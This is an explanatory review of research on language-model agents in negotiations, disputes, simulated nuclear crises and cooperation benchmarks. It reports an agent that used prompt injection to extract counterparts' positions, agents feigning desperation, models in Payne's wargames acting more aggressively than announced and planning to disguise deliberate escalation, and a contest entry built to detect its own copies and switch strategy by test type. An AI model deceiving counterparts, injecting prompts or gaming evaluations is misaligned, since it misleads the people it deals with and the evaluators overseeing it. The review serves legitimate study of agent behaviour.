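*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; final version in *PNAS*, 2026) reports the largest experiment on negotiating style, a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the main round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three exercises, which concerned the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

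GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and separately on *dominance* (firmness in pressing the agent's own interests), so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a subset of the prompts to check these scores.

Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied, all because they reached more deals. Among completed deals in the exercises with several issues, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents did better in the deals they completed and claimed more in price negotiations overall, but they reached agreement less often.

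Warmth lowers an agent's score when failed negotiations are left out and raises it when they are included. Both results are accurate, but the one that includes failures matters more for a principal who badly needs a deal. A principal with a good fallback can more easily risk an impasse. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

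In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more and used more positive language. All three habits were associated with reaching deals, which may explain the effect of warmth. But the participants chose their own prompts, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully the participants had prepared them. The agents themselves gave the satisfaction ratings, though in a validation study similar ratings correlated moderately with people's (r = 0.576).

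Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with Axelrod's finding that "nice" programs, meaning those that never defected first, did well in his tournaments. Warmth in the MIT competition means tone and attention to the other side, so an agent can be warm while it misleads its counterpart or asks for most of the gain.

Warmth is also different from making concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer but closed fewer deals than any of its rivals, while o3 made extreme opening demands and closed the most. A friendly agent can hold out for a good price, and an agent that opens high can still concede enough to reach agreement. A designer who wants more deals without giving away the principal's money might therefore prompt for warmth and test the pace of concessions separately.

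In an earlier draft, based on about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues describe one of the competition's agents, "Inject+Voss". It used prompt injection to make counterparts reveal their positions, then applied gentle pressure whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It claimed more value than any other agent but was in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction.

The agent with the best combined results prepared for each negotiation by listing its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, as its prompt required. It also protected these notes from prompt injection. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and was in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. An agent could therefore claim a lot and still cooperate well, at least in exercises where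 preparation could reveal better trades.

In an older experiment, Bianchi and colleagues found that agents told to act desperate improved their payoffs by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. They reported it in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena. The desperation was false, so it would count as deception under most standards of conduct. It probably worked because GPT-4 responded to the other agent's apparent distress as it would to a person's. Warmth and feigned desperation both benefit when a counterpart responds to tone, but warmth in the MIT competition mainly produced additional deals, whereas the desperate agent profited from its counterpart's generosity.

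### When more information helps

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether negotiations fail less often when agents know more about each other. It used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The markets and rules stayed fixed, and only what each agent knew changed. With the least information, an agent knew only its own values. With *coarse* information, it also knew something general, such as which goods the other side preferred. With *full* information, it knew the other side's exact values. The prompts told every agent to maximize its own gain.

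Full information did the most damage in a *double auction*, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a matched pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. These are the percentages of the possible joint gain that some of the models achieved when copies of the same model filled all six roles:

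| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $70 to a buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $45 and the buyer might bid $60, and they trade. If both figures are public, the seller may ask for $65 because the buyer can afford it, while the buyer bids $45 because the seller can accept it. They don't trade, and they lose the $30 they could have gained between them. In the experiment, full information led sellers played by every model to raise their markups over cost. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the matched pairs could still have produced more than 99% of the possible gain, so their losses came from the prices they named rather than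 from poor matching.

Whether secrecy helps depends on the model and the task. In a second setting, two agents with different supplies of two goods exchanged messages and traded. Full information cut GPT-6 Sol's joint gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When the number of goods rose to ten, full information helped nine of the ten models and barely affected GPT-6 Sol's joint gain. With so many possible exchanges, knowing the exact values helped the agents find good ones, and this outweighed the harder bargaining.

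In the two-good trades, an agent also increased its own gain by reducing the total. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer *extractive* if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the joint gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such offers, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum joint gain and the first agent's fell by 22.5, so an evaluator who looked only at the second agent's payoff would have recorded an improvement even though the joint gain fell.

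In bargaining over a single price, full information led some models to agree more often but on less equal terms. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its average score for balance fell from 0.89 to 0.17. An equal split scores 1, a split of about 67 to 33 scores 0.89, and one of about 96 to 4 scores 0.17. Most of the gain went to whichever agent made the first offer. Full information still improved the overall result for seven of the ten models at six messages, because they had time to reject lopsided offers and reply with better ones.

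Disclosure can also protect a weak negotiator. Without exact values, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. This happened in 8.9% of negotiations with the least information and 5.6% with coarse information, but never with full information. Disclosure didn't prevent misleading arguments, though. In one exchange of goods, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" when it would have raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even trade.

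Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, which proposed the trade with the largest joint gain that both agents would accept. With these values, the mediator achieved nearly the best possible outcomes in the same markets where direct negotiators did better with coarse information. A marketplace designer may want to collect exact values without showing them to the other side, if the principals have reason to trust whoever holds the values.

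### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Negotiators can earn similar totals while behaving very differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colors. Over nine turns, players proposed trades that the other two in their group could accept or decline. Each person earned $4 plus the amount that trading added to the value of their chips.

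The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language-model agents and groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. For every possible trade, it multiplies its gain by the chance someone accepts, then proposes the trade with the highest result. After each response, it removes the values that don't fit and recalculates the probabilities.

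This method favors bold offers. A trade that earns $2 but has a 30% chance of acceptance is worth 60 cents on average, more than the 45 cents expected from a trade that earns 50 cents with a 90% chance. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they gave, and other players often turned them down. Yet they produced the highest total gain in every version of the game, reaching 74% of the maximum in the simplest one.

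GPT-4o's groups gained about as much as the human groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's gained less. People tended to offer roughly as many chips as they asked for, which fits what many of them said afterwards about fairness. The language models made cautious offers that earned them little or lost them money, sometimes giving up to five chips for one. The other players usually accepted these offers. Both models are now old, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a later version of the study with several frontier models, also reports that people and models gained similar amounts by different strategies.

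The Bayesian agents considered only their own gains, but under the chip game's rules this also benefited the group. They never accepted a trade that left them worse off, so every completed trade made both parties better off, and a player whose offer failed lost only a turn. In the double auction, by contrast, each agent had a single chance to name a price, and an overambitious price could lose the trade for good. The chip game also had no conversation or lasting relationships, so players could make greedy offers without getting a reputation that would put off future partners.

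Every group contained only one type of player, so the equal totals for people and GPT-4o don't show that the two would do equally well in a mixed market. A group of agents that all offer five chips for one loses little overall, because what one agent gives away another receives. An agent that made the same offers to Bayesian agents would probably lose much of its gain.

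## Testing agents in disputes and crises

An agent that is good at finding trades may still handle a dispute badly. Suppose Ben buys Ana's van and the gearbox fails a week later. Ben says Ana must have known about the fault, and Ana says she sold the van as it was. If Ben sues and each of them spends $800 on lawyers, they lose $1,600 between them whoever wins, which is more than the $1,000 repair.

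### How a dispute differs from a deal

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated consumer disputes, describes deal-making as forward-looking and disputes as backward-looking. In deal-making, the parties hope to gain something and can usually try someone else if talks fail. In a dispute, they already have a relationship that has gone wrong, and success depends mostly on limiting the losses from ending it. Walking away doesn't restore the situation before the quarrel, since Ben still has a broken van and Ana may face a lawsuit. Each side can also use threats to make the other's fallback worse.

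Anger also affects disputes and deal-making differently. In deal-making, it can signal that a negotiator has reached a limit, which leads the other side to make a concession. In disputes, it tends to provoke more anger, and people start invoking their rights or threatening harm instead of looking for a compromise. About 18% of the human disputes that Hale and colleagues collected ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar deal-making exercise.

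Besides the joint gain and the agent's share of it, an evaluator scoring a dispute needs to know whether the agent turns a calm exchange hostile and how it responds when the other side is hostile first. The evaluator also needs to record threats separately, comparing what the agent said it would do with what it did. An empty threat is a false statement, but carrying out a threat can hurt both sides, so neither a high nor a low rate of follow-through is good in itself.

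Repair is the willingness to apologize, withdraw a harmful move or offer compensation, especially after the agent's own mistake. Durability is whether the settlement lasts. A test that measures it has to continue after the agreement and give each party a chance to break the terms. Hale and colleagues use an easier substitute, a questionnaire that asks whether the process was fair and whether the participant would work with the other person again. They cite research in which such feelings predicted later behavior better than the objective value of the deal.

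### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In the KODIS scenario, a buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and says the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the item was as advertised and all sales were final. Each has read a different version of events and believes the other has posted a damaging review. They can agree on a full or partial refund, the removal of either review, and apologies. Before they chat, each participant divides 100 points among the issues, and the points they win determine a bonus of up to $3. If either walks away, both get $0.70.

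The scenario encourages escalation, but it also rewards a settlement. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, both can get everything they want. Some people still failed to settle. One buyer began by asking the seller to remove a review. After a series of accusations, the seller offered to remove it if the buyer did the same. The buyer replied with an insult, and the dispute ended without a deal.

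Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the anger in each message. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended in a walk-away, sellers responded angrily and buyers became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers didn't return the anger and buyers calmed down. This doesn't prove that the sellers' restraint caused the agreements, because some buyers may have been easier to calm. But it suggests a simple way to test an agent's response to provocation by making it the seller and giving it an angry buyer.

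In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran 250 disputes with each of four models, using copies of the same model for both roles. They compared these with 248 disputes between people. Anger scores run from 0 to 1.

| Participants | Disputes ending in a walk-away | Average rounds | Average anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 0.29 |
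| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.50 |

Claude had the highest anger score but never walked away, so an evaluator who used anger to measure escalation would have ranked it last. The high score may be partly due to the software that scored the anger. It gave 0.87 to a message in which a buyer thanked the seller for offering to remove a review and politely asked for an apology instead of a refund.

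Claude reached more settlements than people did, and the other three models reached fewer. However, the researchers wanted to know how well models imitate people, so they gave each agent a personality profile drawn from the range found among the human participants. An agent working for a customer or a shop would have other instructions. KODIS also contains disputes between people and GPT-4, which the comparison left out. Pairing people with current models in the same setup would show how the models treat an angry person rather than a copy of themselves.

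A second study, by Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, measures escalation by what each party does in reply to the other. It classes threats, accusations and appeals to rules or fairness as competitive. Proposals, concessions, facts and most other remarks are non-competitive. The two main measures are:

escalation ratio = competitive replies to non-competitive turns / partner's non-competitive turns

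de-escalation ratio = non-competitive replies to competitive turns / partner's competitive turns

Suppose a buyer responds with threats to two of a seller's six non-competitive turns and calmly to three of the seller's four competitive turns. The buyer's escalation ratio is 33% and its de-escalation ratio is 75%. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely escalated and usually de-escalated. People sometimes escalated and sometimes de-escalated. They also tended to establish the facts before making proposals, whereas the models mostly opened with proposals and conceded early.

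These ratios are more useful than an anger score because they separate starting a fight from responding to one. They don't distinguish an agent that calms a dispute from one that gives in, so an evaluator has to read them alongside the terms of the settlement. They also count both a polite reference to the refund policy and a threat to ruin someone's business as competitive.

### Diplomacy with a reward for peace

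Some researchers have adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and fight over territory. Under the standard rules, players compete to control the most supply centers, the territories that support armies and fleets. An alliance can help a player for a while, but a lasting peace brings nobody closer to winning. A test based on these rules would therefore penalize an agent that kept the peace.

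*Welfare Diplomacy* (Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring of the game Diplomacy. Each nation earns welfare points for supply centers that it doesn't use to support military units, and its score is its total points. Nations can all do well by disarming, but a disarmed nation is easy to invade. This makes the game a mixed-motive setting, and the welfare total shows how much the players lose by arming themselves.

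Agents built on the best models of the time reached high welfare when they played with one another, and welfare was higher when they communicated more. But when these agents disarmed, players programmed to exploit them could take advantage. The models are now old, and the experiments didn't compare the agents with people. The scoring rule is still useful because it gives players something to gain from peace, which most crisis simulations don't.

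### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of language models in a military setting. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The researchers didn't tell the models that the world was simulated, though a model may suspect it.

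All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were available on every turn, but the prompts gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, and conflicting goals push nations toward a clash. The score measured only escalation, not whether a nation achieved its goals. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a version in which actions score from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so it would take 30 peace initiatives to offset one nuclear attack.

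Elbaum and Panter repeated the scenario without an initial conflict, using Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten simulations for each setting. With the original prompt, the average escalation score was 6.37. When they asked the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before choosing its actions, the score fell to 2.76 and the model stopped launching nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random, without changing the prompt, reduced the score to 3.33.

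Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Their result does show that escalation scores depend heavily on settings that any user can change. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model became better at handling a crisis, because an agent that surrendered everything would also score low. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the simulation can't measure whether nations achieved their objectives.

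### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Some scenarios had a deadline, and the others could run for up to 40 turns.

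In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved simultaneously and saw each other's announcements only afterwards, so they couldn't agree to de-escalate before moving. A nuclear-level action could also go further than intended, and only the player who chose it knew that the extra escalation was an accident.

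At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action anyone took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of choices. These are the results of the games between different models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
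|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline, and its opponents exploited this. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A test that included only scenarios without deadlines would have missed this change. But Payne used different scenarios for the two conditions, so something other than the deadline may have contributed to the change.

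The separate announcements let evaluators check whether models did what they said. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which included threats.

The accidents could also have tested whether models try to repair the damage from a mistake, since a leader could have admitted the mistake and stepped back. Payne quotes Gemini and Claude planning instead to benefit from their accidents, by letting the opponent believe they were reckless or by using the accident to disguise a deliberate escalation. The quotations show that models can reason this way, but Payne doesn't say how often they did.

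The rules strongly favored escalation. Whoever took the more aggressive action generally gained territory at the other side's expense, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could learn this from the results of earlier turns. Some leaders were also told in their prompts that their opportunity might not come again. One leader was described as worried about looking weak and the other as prone to dramatic gestures. The models could make concessions, but the scoring did not reward a settlement.

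When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert, in 40 turns. One side still won under Payne's rules because the other had slowly lost territory, though a human observer might call the game a success for both. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave if peace were worth something to both sides.

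### Does the model or the game cause the escalation?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so a game without people provides data about language models but little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold. They are also not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, while much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture of what leaders actually do.

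League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reply that human leaders will increasingly make decisions with help from AI systems, so the systems' behavior is worth studying in its own right. Theirs is the stronger position for an evaluator of agents, who is testing the agent itself. Their argument does not rebut Panda and Reddie's warning about using such games to predict what people would do.

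League and Dawson also doubt that training texts are the whole explanation. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which models described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, and they did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

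Payne addresses the possible objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to escalate. Each model kept its distinctive style whichever side it played, and different models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the setting didn't dictate every move, but it can't show how much the setting and the scoring raised escalation overall, because Payne never ran the games without them.

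The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's study. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the game ended before it could respond to the accident. Payne reports this too, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach all-out war, which only Gemini chose deliberately.

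A larger test without territory to win found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, to each of 76 crises. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

Part of the contrast with Payne comes from counting games rather than individual choices. A game of 16 turns involves 32 choices, so even if each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 48% of games would contain at least one. That is still far below 95%. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the scoring or the way two players provoke each other over many turns.

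Jensen and colleagues also found that a single answer is unreliable. They asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The average rate of nuclear threats and attacks was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than a bias.

The list of options can also hide cooperative answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, but the original options were only to cooperate or not. An evaluator who used only those options would have counted some conditional cooperators as uncooperative.

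Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. The closest comparison of models with humans is a 2024 wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China and had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in it as significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are now old, and their choices changed with the wording of the scenario.

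League and Dawson propose running one model several hundred times in one scenario, while varying whether it has a set goal and whether it chooses from a list. A test of cooperation should also vary whether both sides score points for a settlement, as in Welfare Diplomacy, giving eight versions in all. If the model still escalates when it has not been told to win and would gain from peace, the game's design is no longer a good explanation for the escalation. Testing human players in the same eight versions would show whether people would have avoided escalating.

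## Choosing partners and ranking agents

In Payne's crisis games, other models exploited GPT-5.2's restraint, but similar restraint avoided nuclear war when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself. More generally, Tewolde and colleagues argue that when interests partly conflict, an evaluator can measure an agent only relative to a population of other agents. A cooperation score therefore depends on the agent's partners as well as the agent.

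### Copies, other models, scripts and people

A copy of the agent is the easiest partner to arrange, but a good result with a copy may not carry over to strangers, because copies share habits and can adopt the same convention without discussing it. A model that knows it is facing a copy also has an unusual reason to cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites early work suggesting that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

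Other models, used as partners, are closer to what an agent would meet in a real market. But the results depend on which models the evaluator includes, and they become outdated as new models replace old ones. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With six models and three roles, as in CoopEval's public goods game, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to fill the roles. And when two models fail to reach a deal, it is often hard to tell which one caused the failure.

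Scripted characters solve that problem because the evaluator knows exactly how they behave. Every agent can face the same stubborn seller or trusting neighbor. But a script covers only the behavior its designer thought of.

People are the right test partners for an agent that will deal with the public, but testing with them is slow and expensive. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiation sessions involving people and more than 25,000 between models. The students in their study negotiated only with GPT-5, so the results can't be used to rank models by how they treat people.

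Zhu and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself to measure how much joint gain it could create, and with other models to see which bargained hardest. Students provided a human comparison. Keeping these results separate is better than averaging over all partners, because an average would hide a model that cooperates with its copies and exploits everyone else.

### A counterpart with known preferences

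*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from a scripted counterpart. The agent, as buyer or seller, negotiates a single price with a program. From the program's offers and messages, the agent has to infer three hidden characteristics: the worst price the program will accept, its urgency, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

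Fixed rules determine what the program does. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is better, urgency is higher or the deadline is near. When it counters, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit, with some random variation. For example, a seller that last asked for $100, has a limit of $60 and concedes a quarter of the gap would now ask for about $90. GPT-5.2 then puts the move into words but can't change it.

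Because the rules are known, the evaluator can calculate the best play by working backwards from the last round. Suppose the agent is selling an item that it values at $40. In the last round, the buyer has a 50% chance of accepting $60 and a 90% chance of accepting $50. Asking for $60 earns $10 on average and asking for $50 earns $9, so the agent should ask for $60. One round earlier, the agent can expect to earn $10 by waiting, so it should turn down an offer of $48, which would earn $8, and accept $52, which would earn $12. Repeating the calculation for every earlier round gives a complete plan.

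Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on the same 1,800 negotiations. In the table, the share counts failed negotiations as zero, and the last column compares each agent with the calculated plan.

| Agent | Deals when one was possible | Agent's share of the joint gain | Percentage of best possible play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
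| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining gap | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% |

All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed nearly every possible deal, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. Their shares differ much more. When no price suited both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal.

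The scores measure bargaining skill rather than cooperation, because an agent that negotiates only a price raises its score mainly by leaving less for the counterpart. The last two columns suggest that the best possible play takes roughly 90% of the joint gain. To measure cooperation, an evaluator could keep the scripted counterpart and change the goal, for example to finding the best play that still leaves the counterpart a third of the gain. If the negotiation covered several issues, the same method could find the play that produces the largest joint gain.

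Testing an agent against a known counterpart also helps explain a poor score. Zhang and colleagues repeated negotiations after telling the agent the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible characteristics, and again after telling it the counterpart's actual characteristics. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap to the best possible play remained even when it knew the actual characteristics, so it couldn't use the information. For Claude Opus 4.7, knowing the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but knowing the actual characteristics closed all of it. It even did better than the calculated plan, which only approximates the best possible play.

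Every model took a smaller share when the counterpart's wording reflected its true stance than when the wording revealed little. The difference was 6.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.9 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure in which friendly messages lead agents to concede too much and pressure makes them brittle. Under a different scoring rule, some concessions to a friendly counterpart might count as reciprocity.

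### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest tested agents more broadly, in several environments and with a mixture of partners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, its main aim was to build a community of researchers who work on cooperation between language models. A second aim was to learn which agent designs lead to more cooperation. The contest ran in autumn 2024, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

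Smith and colleagues separate each scenario into an environment, which sets the rules and possible rewards, and a background population, made up of the other characters. They can then change one while keeping the other fixed. If an agent haggles well with generous merchants and badly with stubborn ones in the same environment, the difference is due to the merchants.

The contest used five environments:

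| Environment | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose moves in small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices among two to four merchants |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough workers join |
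| State Formation | Form an alliance between two villages against raiders and keep their own villagers on side |

In a *resident* test, the focal agent (the one being tested) plays most of the characters and background agents play the rest. In the strike example, most of the workers are copies of the focal agent, and the test measures whether they can keep the strike going even if a few scripted workers refuse to join. In a *visitor* test, background agents are the majority and the focal agent is the newcomer. In the same example, it joins a workforce that has its own habits and must work out whether a strike is under way and what the others expect of it.

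An agent that cooperated only with its own copies could do well as a resident but badly as a visitor. Two teams tried to exploit this. One built an agent called Sherlock to recognize copies of itself and change its strategy depending on which kind of test it was in. The other gave its agent a way to detect clones. Neither agent did well in the main rating of 26 agents (the 25 entries and a baseline), where Sherlock finished 23rd and the other 20th.

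For two months, teams could submit agents once a day and see how they scored on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the final versions on 14 held-out scenarios, which differed from the public ones in time, place, number of players and background characters. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams supplied only the scaffold. This prevented teams from winning by paying for a stronger model, but it also means the results can't be used to rank models.

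The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple design called the rational agent. Scores varied a great deal between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored an estimated 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. In the strike scenario, this might mean confronting a worker who accepts the higher wage without having joined the strike. These estimates come from a statistical model with only 14 scenarios,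 many with several labels, so the effect of any one ability is uncertain.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues don't give figures for the drop, but they suggest that the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder, because some included uncooperative characters and the public ones did not. Participants also complained in a survey that the evaluation model had changed partway through the contest. A future contest could separate these possible causes by running the final agents on both sets of scenarios with the same model.

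Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the score of 0.426 is of historical interest. Smith and colleagues attribute some failures, such as losing track of the goal, to the model itself. No later Concordia Contest appears to have published results. *MindGames* (2026) describes a NeurIPS 2025 competition that also put language-model agents into several games, but the competition focused on social and strategic reasoning. Separate resident and visitor tests and hidden scenarios would work just as well with newer models.

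### Averages and the problem of copies

After the matches, the evaluator has to turn a table of results into a ranking. The simplest method is to average each agent's points over all partners. Take the three programs from the earlier example, which play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each program, including a copy of themselves:

| Program | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Average | Average if tit-for-tat is entered twice |
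|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | 9 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Always defect | 30 | 12 | 10 | 17.3 | 16.0 |

With one entry of each program, "always defect" ranks first. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat puts tit-for-tat first, although no program has changed its behavior. A plain average gives every partner on the list equal weight, as if all were equally common and important. That is rarely true of a list of language models, which may include several versions from one company. CoopEval, for example, includes Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning.

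### Elo and PieArena's model of shares

Elo is a rating system from chess. It predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings, then raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with a larger change after a surprise. On the usual scale, the expected result for player A, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half, is:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

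Elo assumes that one player's win is the other's loss. If an evaluator applied it to the points in each match above, "always defect" would come first because it outscores both of the others. Tit-for-tat would do no better than "always cooperate", since each draws with the other and loses to the defector. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat would not help, because Elo treats a match between the two copies as a draw, just like a match between two defectors, even though the copies earn 20 points each and the defectors only 10.

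Smith and colleagues used Elo as their main rating because the random settings of their scenarios made raw scores hard to compare. The top agent was rated 1588 and the fourth 1564, which on the usual scale means that the top agent would come out ahead of the fourth about 53% of the time. Elo gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ratings are also updated after each match, so the order of the matches can affect them.

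In bargaining, a narrow win and a crushing one are very different, but Elo treats them alike. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a rating from the difference between the two sides' shares of the joint gain. It predicts that difference as follows:

expected difference = tanh(½ × [θ₁ − θ₂ + γf + φ])

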